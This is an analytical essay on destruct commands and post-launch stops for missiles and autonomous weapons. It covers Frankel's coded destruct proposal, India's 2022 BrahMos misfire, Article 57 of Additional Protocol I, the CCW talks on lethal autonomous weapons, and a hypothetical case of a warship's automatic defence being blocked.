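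## Missiles in flight: destruct commands and the fear that an enemy could send them

Missiles usually carry a destruct system during test flights but not when deployed with nuclear warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American group that campaigns on nuclear weapons, writes that nuclear missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be called back or retargeted after launch. They also have no self-destruct mechanism for aborting a mistaken launch, though India's may be an exception.

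A destruct system does the same job on a test missile as on a space rocket, and using it by mistake destroys one missile. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, recalls that a safety officer came within seconds of destroying the third Trident II test missile. In a war, an enemy who learned the destruct command might be able to destroy a country's whole missile force.

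Strategic Air Command, which ran America's land-based nuclear missiles during the Cold War, refused to put destruct systems on operational missiles because it worried that the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes his account. The worry was reasonable, but it concerned a poorly protected destruct command, and engineers can protect such a command.

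The United States relies instead on safeguards before launch. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes one of them, the permissive action link, which requires someone to enter a code before a warhead will arm. The Arms Control Association says the Air Force's rules for nuclear software make it far easier to block a launch than to enable one. These safeguards reduce the need to stop a missile after launch, but they do not help if a missile launches despite them or if leaders order a launch because of a false warning.

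### Frankel's destruct codes

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed fitting every nuclear missile with a coded receiver, which he called a "destructive action link". He argued that the United States had already accepted the principle. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to respond to an accident with one of its nuclear weapons by making every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel searched archives and talked with former officials but found no official study of how to do this to a missile in flight.

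His system has five steps:

1. Sensors near the silos, and satellites that see the heat of a rocket's exhaust, detect the launch.
2. The information goes to a control centre.
3. Whoever has the authority to launch nuclear weapons decides whether to abort.
4. The centre sends the missile's code through satellites.
5. The government tells the threatened country where the missile is, so that it can watch the destruction.

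*Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* puts an intercontinental missile's flight time between the United States and Russia at less than 30 minutes. Frankel's design allows ten minutes for sending the codes repeatedly, which leaves less than 20 for everything before that. A Patriot crew has less time, but here the decision may require finding out whether somebody in a distant silo or submarine had a valid order. Frankel therefore expected to destroy most missiles in space, after their engines had burned out. He calculated that a satellite transmitter would need only 12 watts. Most of the cost would come from launching satellites and fitting warheads with antennas and receivers.

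Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheaper than blowing it up, but the threatened country would still see a warhead coming and might retaliate unless it had proof that the danger was over. Frankel noted that a conventional explosion could be faked, and suggested detonating the warhead itself at very low yield, high above the Earth, where satellites could detect the X-rays. This is the least attractive part of his plan, because a government that had just frightened its rival with a missile would have to reassure it with a nuclear explosion. For cruise missiles, which fly like aircraft, he made the better suggestion of sending them to an uninhabited place such as an ocean.

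### Objections and replies

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked destruct codes, mainly because the codes could make their weapons more complex and less reliable. Any added receiver and explosive can fail. If faults destroyed 1 missile in 200, a force of 400 would lose two, which is a small but real loss. The commanders still preferred destruct codes to locks on their missiles, because a code takes effect only after launch and so does not stop a captain from firing.

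Frankel wanted nuclear-armed cruise missiles to transmit a radio signal at launch because satellites cannot detect their weak heat, but the signal could also reveal the location of the ship or submarine that fired them. He suggested delaying the signal, which is feasible because these missiles take hours to reach their targets.

A further objection is that leaders who can abort a launch may be more willing to order one. Frankel thought the ability to abort could also help a country that fires its land-based missiles as soon as it detects an attack, before they can be destroyed in their silos, by giving it about 20 minutes to check that the attack was real. He mentioned that a president might "play chicken" with weapons in flight but thought this unrealistic. He probably dismissed the danger too quickly, because the other side's satellites would detect the launch at once and its leaders would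 have no reason to assume that anyone meant to cancel it. They might respond with missiles that nobody could call back.

Cole (2001) reports in *Strategic Weapons* that Sam Nunn, a former US senator, wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to install self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles. Nunn thought this would protect against accidental or unauthorised launches more cheaply and effectively than missile defence. The comparison is fair for those launches, although missile defence might also help against deliberate ones. Few people seem to have replied to the proposal in print.

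### Securing the command

A missile must be able to distinguish its owner's destruct command from an enemy's. Frankel proposed giving each missile its own random 32-bit number and having it self-destruct only when it receives that number. There are about 4.3 billion possible numbers, so if the missile accepted 100 attempts and ignored any further ones, an enemy guessing at random would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of destroying it. Even against 1,000 missiles, the chance of destroying even one would be about 1 in 43,000.

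Stealing a code is easier than guessing it, particularly because the owner has to change the codes regularly and send the new ones between missile and control centre. Frankel proposed hiding each new code by combining it with a secret random key held at both ends. This is unbreakable if no key is used twice. If a key protects two codes, a spy who has intercepted both messages and later obtains the expired code can work out the key and read the current code. People may guard an expired code carelessly because it looks harmless.

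An enemy could also record a genuine stop command and retransmit it, which is called a replay. A replay is useless if the original command destroyed the missile and no other missile shares its code. Replays matter much more when the weapon survives the stop. For example, an operator might call off a loitering munition's dive and return it to circling. If the command is the same every time, the enemy can replay it whenever the munition dives again. Numbering the commands solves this, because the munition can ignore any number it has already received.

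Digital signatures can reduce the harm from capture. The weapon holds a key that can check a command but cannot produce one, so an enemy who takes apart a captured missile cannot use its key to send destruct commands to the others. Capturing a control station is worse, because it holds the signing key. Weapons would accept any command signed with it, so the owner has to cancel the key before the enemy uses it.

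Frankel worried most about spies and about the number of codes kept in one place. A spy at a missile field could compromise only that field's missiles, while one at a national command centre might compromise most of the force. He suggested splitting each code so that several centres have to cooperate. Requiring more centres makes it harder for an enemy to obtain a complete code, but also makes it more likely that the owner can't assemble one when needed. Suppose, using invented figures, that an enemy has a 5% chance of penetrating any one centre, each centre has a 10% chance of being out of contact when its owner needs it, and these events are independent.

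| Who holds the code | Chance that the enemy can send it | Chance that the owner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One centre | 5% | 10% |
| Two centres, both needed | 0.25% | 19% |
| Three centres, any two enough | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring both of two centres to send the destruct command makes theft much harder, but also makes it more likely that a missile launched by mistake will fly on. Requiring any two out of three improves on a single centre in both respects. The benefit shrinks if the centres share something, such as a contractor who maintains the software at all three.

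An insider with legitimate access is harder to guard against. Frankel wanted different people to handle launching and destroying missiles at every level without the authority to decide on a launch. Otherwise, the officer who launches a missile without permission might also be the one responsible for destroying it.

His last safeguard was a second code that permanently switches off a missile's destruct receiver. Leaders would send this "disable code" after an irrevocable decision to attack, making any destruct codes the enemy had stolen useless. He advised against sending it after a launch on warning, since the warning might be false. The disable code is a clever answer to the fear that the Soviets would detonate every missile in flight, but it works only if it reaches the missiles. An enemy who had the destruct codes and could jam the disable signal could still destroy them.

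### The BrahMos that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan during what it called routine maintenance. The missile was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. Pakistani officials said that it was unarmed and hurt nobody.

| Local time in Pakistan | Event |
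|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Pakistan's air force detects the missile 104 km inside India |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near Mian Channu, having flown 124 km inside Pakistan |

India's launch crew had longer than these times suggest. Indian officials said the missile took off near Ambala, almost 175 km from where Pakistan first saw it, and it would have taken three to five minutes to fly that far. The range is wide because the reported figures conflict. Pakistan put the speed at Mach 2.5 to 3, but 124 km in under four minutes is about 550 metres per second, well below that. On these estimates, India had six to eight minutes after launch before the missile reached the border.

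Six minutes might have been long enough for a person to stop the missile, because the crew would have noticed the launch immediately. But Pakistani officials say India did not use its military hotline to warn Pakistan, and India took two days to make a public statement. If the delay came from confusion rather than a decision to stay silent, six minutes might have been too short for anyone with authority to order the missile destroyed.

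India probably had no way to destroy the BrahMos missile in flight after accidentally firing it in 2022. According to the Federation of American Scientists, India's nuclear missiles can destroy themselves in flight but the BrahMos apparently cannot. The Indian government has confirmed neither claim. If both are true, India protects its neighbours better from an accident with a nuclear missile than from one with a conventional missile, although Pakistan might not know which kind was coming. Three days after the crash, Pakistan asked in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (Press Information Department, 2022) whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed. Pakistan also demanded a joint investigation, but India relied on its own.

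India's defence ministry first blamed a "technical malfunction", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August an air force inquiry instead blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*. The Economic Times reported that the air force later told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box while the launcher was about to move in a road convoy. This violated a procedure from the previous year.

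One of the dismissed officers challenged the findings, alleging that colleagues had overridden safety messages and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force rejected his accusation against a senior officer and said it was "completely false" that he could not have prevented the launch. According to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023), he also said that he had trained only in maintenance, not operations. If warnings did appear and the crew ignored them, the safeguards before launch depended on the same people whose mistakes they were supposed to catch. A destruct command controlled by a separate headquarters would not have depended on that crew.

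The government's own lawyer told the court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war". Pakistan had put bases and strike aircraft on high alert but did not try to shoot the missile down, and its officials explained that different measures apply in peacetime. Pakistan might have responded differently to the same flight during a border crisis.

### Weapons that accept a second order

Some conventional weapons already accept commands after launch. Recent versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile have a satellite link that lets operators redirect them to another target. Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, has a "wave-off" function that lets the operator cancel a dive and return it to circling. A weapon can therefore accept radio commands and still be useful in war. The stakes are lower than with nuclear missiles, since an enemy who stops one Switchblade saves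 one target and alerts the owner to a problem with the link.

Redirecting a missile is more useful than destroying it, but a forged redirect command is also more dangerous than a forged destruct command, because an enemy might send the missile at its owner or at a hospital. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the missile accept only destinations that planners loaded before launch, which could include an empty disposal area. Pakistani officials at first thought the BrahMos was heading for a firing range in the Indian state of Rajasthan, which would have been a suitable disposal area.

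A weapon that has been waved off still has to come down somewhere. In May 2025, during a brief war with Pakistan, India sent Harop loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha. General Anil Chauhan, India's former defence chief, said in 2026 that one of them had run out of fuel and hit the Kirana Hills, about 10 km away, according to NDTV Profit's *Operation Sindoor*. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* links the hills to Pakistan's nuclear programme. Chauhan's account is convenient for India, which has always denied aiming at the site.

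If he is right, a missing target led to a strike on a place nobody had chosen. Planners can prevent this by reserving enough fuel for the munition to reach an empty disposal area. If that area is 60 km away, a munition that flies at 50 metres per second must head there with at least 20 minutes of fuel left, which is a sixth of a two-hour flight. Planners may be reluctant to give up that much searching time, particularly when the munition is over enemy territory.

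### Automatic stops without a command

A missile can also destroy itself automatically when it leaves a planned corridor, as some space rockets do. This leaves no command for an enemy to forge or steal, or for an insider to send during flight. However, an enemy can trigger the self-destruct with false navigation data, so the designer has to protect the navigation sensors instead of a command code.

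A corridor check would probably have let the BrahMos through. Indian defence sources said the missile followed the path it would have taken in a conflict, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests that its wartime waypoints were already loaded but its target was not. The mistake was the launch itself, which a check on the route cannot detect.

Software could make a missile destroy itself at a border unless commanders have lifted the restriction for a war. An enemy would gain little by triggering this in peacetime, when there are no intended strikes to stop. But commanders must lift the restriction on every missile when a war starts, and any launcher that misses the order will fire missiles that destroy themselves at the border.

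A missile could also require confirmation after launch. If a separate headquarters did not send a "continue" code within the first minute, the missile would dive into a designated area. Unlike a destruct command, this would work against an accident nobody had noticed. An enemy would also have to block a message instead of forging one. Blocking it is difficult while the missile is still near its launcher, but if an attack cut the headquarters' communications, its missiles would be lost too. The missile might also come down on the owner's own citizens, although an unarmed missile landing in an Indian field would have been much less dangerous than one landing in Pakistan.

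### When having a stop is more dangerous than lacking one

Over a given period, let a be the chance of a mistaken launch, s the chance that the stop works, and M the harm it would prevent. Let w be the chance that the country has to fire deliberately, c the chance that an enemy can then trigger the stop, and L the harm from losing those missiles. Leaving malfunctions aside, the stop is worth having if:

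a × s × M > w × c × L

A destruct command is fairly clearly worthwhile for a conventional missile near a nuclear-armed neighbour. Suppose that over ten years there is a 1% chance of a mistaken launch, which the command stops 90% of the time, and a 10% chance of war. Suppose also that, in a war, there is a 5% chance that the enemy has the codes and destroys 20 missiles before the owner notices and switches the receivers off. The command then reduces the chance of a mistaken strike by 0.9 percentage points, at an expected loss of a tenth of a missile. It is worthwhile if one mistaken strike is worse than losing about 11 missiles, and India's government, which spoke of war, would presumably agree that it is.

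The case for a destruct command is harder to make for nuclear missiles, because an enemy who has the codes may be more willing to attack. Suppose the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch in a given period is 1 in 10,000 and the command works 90% of the time. It then prevents 0.9 mistaken strikes per 10,000 periods. If the enemy has a 1 in 100 chance of stealing the codes, and having them raises the chance that it attacks by one percentage point, the command causes one extra attack per 10,000 periods. A deliberate attack would also do far more damage than a single stray missile. On these numbers, Strategic Air Command was right to refuse destruct commands.

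The result depends heavily on that one-percentage-point increase, which nobody can measure. An enemy would need to be confident that its stolen codes still worked before it attacked, and Frankel's disable code and frequent code changes give it good reason to doubt this. If the increase were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the stop would be worthwhile even if a deliberate attack were 100 times as bad as a mistaken strike. The argument against destruct codes is weaker than it sounds, but a government would have to trust its enemy to share its confidence that the codes are secure.

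Choosing when to disable the receivers is also difficult. Frankel wanted them active in peacetime and during a crisis, and disabled once war was certain. But a crisis makes mistaken launches more likely and is also when the enemy has most to gain from stopping real ones. A government that disables the receivers early loses the ability to destroy a mistakenly launched missile when it is most likely to need it, while one that waits is relying on the secrecy of its codes.

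## The legal duty to cancel an attack, and who answers for a stop

International law already requires armed forces to stop some attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty's definition of attacks includes acts of violence "in defence", so the rule covers an air-defence battery as well as a drone hunting for tanks.

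Like the later texts on military AI, the article does not specify who must cancel the attack or to whom the mistake must become apparent. This mattered less in 1977, because a person aimed most weapons and could often see the target or hear about it. Today, if a drone chooses its own target while an enemy is jamming its link, there may be no one watching when an ambulance arrives.

### Who has to notice

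Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians. This fits badly with a reading one could argue for, that the duty to cancel never arises if nobody is watching, because nothing becomes apparent to anybody. That reading would also let an army avoid the duty by not looking. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a policy note for a British advocacy group, argues that attackers must be able to assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. On her reading, using a weapon that nobody can stop might break the law even if it hits only lawful targets.

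Artillery is legal even though gunners cannot recall a shell after firing it. This supports allowing other weapons that cannot be recalled if their flights are short, but the comparison gets weaker the longer a weapon stays active. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, while a loitering munition may search for half an hour. If something changes at 5% of targets every ten minutes, as in the earlier drone example, the chance of a change is about 0.3% during a 40-second flight and about 14% during a 30-minute one.

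The duty to cancel also depends on when the attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. If an attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, the duty lasts a few seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, in which case the duty lasts the whole half hour. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) supports this by citing Amended Protocol II, which applies several of its rules from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

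The ICRC adds that commanders must assess every possible strike before activation, including the effect of any change they can reasonably foresee. If ambulances often use a road, the commander must choose an area without that road or a time when it is empty, and cannot count on calling off the attack. Only a stop during the flight can protect against changes that nobody could foresee.

### Whether software can cancel an attack

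The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machines, although machines may carry out technical tasks. On this view, software could cancel an attack, but people would have to decide beforehand what conditions require it.

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual nevertheless treats calling off an attack in response to new information as a precaution that commanders may take. Like the ICRC, the manual holds that the rules on attacks bind people, since a weapon cannot have obligations, but it reaches a more permissive conclusion. In its view, the law does not require a weapon to make legal judgements, so a commander may use one that makes none, provided that the commander's own decision is lawful. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States listed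 automatic self-destruction and self-deactivation among the ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians.

Some academic lawyers are closer to the American view. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that the precautions an attacker must take depend on what is feasible. If a weapon with a working link to an operator would spare more civilians without any military disadvantage, the attacker should use that one. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, the researcher Anja Dahlmann described "boxed autonomy" at the UN talks in 2018. Under this arrangement, people set all the safeguards in advance, and the machine follows predefined failure modes when it detects a problem.

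Such a box handles some parts of Article 57(2)(b) better than others. Software can sometimes detect that a target is not military, for example by recognising an airliner's radio signal or a red cross on a roof. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is harder. Suppose a commander decides that destroying a radar would justify an expected loss of at most two civilian lives. The munition's camera detects 12 people nearby, each with a 25% chance of dying. The expected loss is three, so the munition breaks off the attack, as the commander intended.

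Suppose instead that the camera detects four people, for an expected loss of one civilian. The munition attacks, but the air raid that the radar was threatening has just been called off, so destroying the radar no longer justifies that loss. Headquarters knows the raid is off but may not know about the four people, while the camera can detect the people but not the change of plan. Software can therefore carry out part of the duty to cancel an attack, but the rest requires a link to someone who knows the target's current military value.

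### What the UN talks have produced

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair repeatedly revised. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), provides that states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism that automatically destroys, deactivates or neutralises them.

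"And/or" has the same effect as "or" in the Defense Innovation Board's "human or automated", so a weapon that nobody can reach would comply if it destroyed itself after an hour. It would comply even if an hour were far too long, because "in a timely manner" applies only to deactivation.

A timer would also do little to fulfil Article 57(2)(b), because it runs out at the same moment whether or not a reason to cancel or suspend the attack has become apparent. The ICRC's proposal is better on this point. The ICRC calls for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, and for self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary". This seems to make the automatic mechanism a fallback, whereas the UN draft makes it an equal alternative.

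Other clauses in the December draft would reduce the need for a stop. Under them, states should limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. States should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, which would prevent it from extending its own time limit.

The wording kept changing after December, so the December clause on deactivation shows what delegations had provisionally accepted but may not match the group's final report. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four later versions, ending with that report. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the last week of talks, the chair says he amended the paragraphs on human judgement and control to strike a balance between delegations.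 He also removed a paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

The group adopted that report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the report includes a requirement of human judgement and control, measures for exercising it, and provisions on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained there that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

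In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the report allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorised. It added that the report's references to control and judgement do not require constant direct human control. If other states read the report the same way, a ship could defend itself automatically within limits that its officers set before sailing.

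Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision. Russia and the United States are among those that have opposed new binding rules.

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The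 ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations.

On this timetable, a binding rule about stopping autonomous weapons is unlikely before the end of 2028, and any protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Until then, states have to rely on Article 57 and their own policies.

### Blaming a person, blaming a rule

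People who insist on a human stop usually argue that a person can judge context and can be held to account. The argument about context is sound when the person has information that the software lacks and enough time to use it. For example, an operator may have heard on the radio that a column of buses is evacuating a school. The Patriot crews of 2003 had hardly any such information, and at most about a minute to use it.

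Intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime, but failing to stop a weapon by mistake usually is not. An operator who misses a warning may face military discipline at most. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation if they violate the treaty. It remains responsible even if software should have stopped the weapon.

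An operator with little real control may also be wrongly blamed for a failure in the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. A veto window of a few seconds makes this more likely, because the record will show that the operator could have pressed the button and didn't. The December draft would reduce the danger somewhat by calling on states to provide understandable interfaces and training, but it doesn't call for enough time to decide.

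Responsibility for an automatic stop belongs to the people who wrote, approved and deployed the rule that triggered it. The Defense Innovation Board's list of "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" roughly divides this responsibility. Engineers and the officials who approve their design answer for development, whoever fields the system in a particular place answers for deployment, and the commander and crew answer for use. Responsibility for outcomes, a word the Pentagon dropped from the list, is the hardest to assign because outcomes depend on the other three.

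The main advantage of this arrangement is that somebody can examine the rule before anyone gets hurt, whereas an operator's split-second judgement leaves little to examine even afterwards. The main disadvantage is that responsibility can become so widely shared that nobody feels it. The official who approved a threshold may have retired by the time it fails. In *Box V* (2026), its statement to the March talks, the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility cannot pass to machines. That principle rules out blaming the software, but it does not help to divide the blame among the many people involved.

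A badly set threshold also does more damage than one operator's mistake, because it affects every ship or battery that carries the software. This is a good reason to require approval from someone more senior for the threshold than for any single engagement.

### The asymmetry argument

One attractive position is that using force should require a person, while anything may stop it. On this view, nobody has to justify an automatic stop, and accountability matters only when a weapon fires. Article 57 supports this position in one respect, because it sometimes requires an attacker to break off an attack and never forbids it. Designers who add an automatic check to an offensive weapon therefore cannot violate the article by making the weapon stop too often.

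The objection is that some weapons protect people, who may die if a false stop disables the air defence of a city or a ship. The protocol gives them little protection. Article 57 regulates attacks, and switching off a defence is not an attack. Article 58 requires states to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. One could argue that a badly designed stop violates this duty, but the article does not mention soldiers or sailors.

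Holding a stop to a lower standard than a shot is therefore reasonable for a munition sent to destroy an empty depot, but wrong for an interceptor. It is also doubtful for some offensive weapons. A drone attacking a mortar is not classed as a defensive system, but it may be the only thing keeping the mortar from killing a platoon. It is better to ask whether anyone's life depends on the weapon working than whether the weapon is defensive. If a life does depend on it, the person who approves the automatic stop should have the same authority and face the same scrutiny as a person who approves a shot.

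### A ship that stops defending itself

In a hypothetical case, an American destroyer in a war zone has a defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The software blocks the gun if it estimates at least a 10% chance that the target is an airliner. An enemy missile approaches while transmitting an airliner's identification code. The software estimates a 12% chance that it is an airliner and blocks the gun 50 seconds before impact. The missile hits the ship and kills 30 sailors.

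The 10% threshold came from the cost rule set out earlier. Its designers assumed that the destroyer would sail with other ships, which would probably shoot down a missile that its own gun let through. They estimated that a wrongly blocked gun would cost 20 lives on average, and that shooting down an airliner would cost 180:

20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

An admiral then sent the destroyer out alone. Without other ships to help, wrongly blocking the gun would lead to 30 deaths on average, so the threshold should have risen to 30 / (30 + 180), or about 14%. At that setting, the gun would have fired. The designers had chosen a sensible threshold for the conditions they expected, but nobody updated it when those changed.

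This calculation gives a sailor's life the same weight as a passenger's. Some lawyers would object, since a sailor on a warship is a lawful target and an airline passenger is not. If the passengers counted double, the threshold for a lone ship would be 30 / (30 + 360), or about 8%, and the software would have been right to block the gun. Whether anybody made a mistake therefore depends partly on this weighting, a moral judgement that somebody should have written down beforehand.

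The crew could override the block. The gun had to fire at least 5 seconds before impact, which left them 45 seconds. The operator took 20 seconds to notice the warning and 5 to decide. A second officer took 12 to confirm the decision, and the gun took 11 to restart. That makes 48 seconds, 3 more than the crew had.

Whether the operator was negligent should be judged by how long other trained operators take to notice the warning. If half of them need more than 20 seconds in exercises, this operator did about as well as could be expected, and the fault lies with a procedure that most crews could not complete in time. This is so even if an investigator correctly finds that the sailors would have lived had the operator noticed the warning in 17 seconds.

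| Who might answer | Possible ground | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Dereliction of duty under US military law | What the screen displayed and when, and other operators' times in exercises |
| Captain | Negligently hazarding a vessel, also an offence under military law | Whether the captain knew the threshold and could change it |
| Admiral | Dereliction of duty, for sending the ship out alone without a new threshold | The order, and any warning that the threshold assumed other ships |
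| Official who approved the threshold | Dereliction of duty, or loss of the post | The estimates of 20 and 180 lives, the test results and the signature |
| Software company | Liability for a defective product | The government's specifications and the company's warnings |
| Enemy commander | Perfidy, a violation of the law of war | A recording of the missile's transmissions |

Only the enemy commander could be held responsible under the law of war. Perfidy means using a false claim to protected status, such as that of a civilian aircraft, to kill or injure an enemy. Merely jamming the radar until the software became uncertain would have been lawful. The rest of the table depends on American law, because international law mostly leaves states to deal with harm they cause to their own forces.

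The December UN draft has the same gap. It requires states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. The downing of an airliner because the block failed would probably qualify, but the deaths of sailors because the block stopped a shot it should have allowed would not. An instrument that regulates automatic stops should require an investigation in both cases.

The sailors' families would probably lose in court. Since 1950, American courts have not let service members sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The US Supreme Court also protects a military contractor from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The company's warnings would be the crucial evidence. British law is somewhat more open to such suits.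 In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed families of soldiers killed in Iraq to pursue claims that the Ministry of Defence had failed to provide suitable equipment.

The attack on the frigate USS Stark is a partial precedent for how a navy assigns blame. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors while its automatic defensive gun was on standby. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, and both left the service. People on board the Stark were responsible for the gun's mode. If the Navy assigned blame the same way for the invented destroyer, it would punish a captain for a number that somebody else had chosen.

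Whether the Navy can do better than that depends on the ship's records. The ship would have to log the software version, the threshold in force, the raw sensor data, each estimate the software made, what the displays showed, and every command. Logging only the alarms would not be enough, because investigators of a missed stop would need the estimates that stayed below the threshold, such as a 9% estimate for a real airliner. The clocks also have to agree. If the gun's clock were 4 seconds ahead of the operator console's, investigators could answer the 3-second question wrongly.

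In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states in August to keep the draft's requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability is the closest the draft comes to a duty to keep logs. In the last week of talks, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard all of the paragraph's terms as agreed, and added a clarification. A navy can keep good logs without such a duty, but it needs to get them off the ship, since a missile that kills the crew may also destroy the recorder. Many merchant ships already carry a recorder that floats free if they sink.
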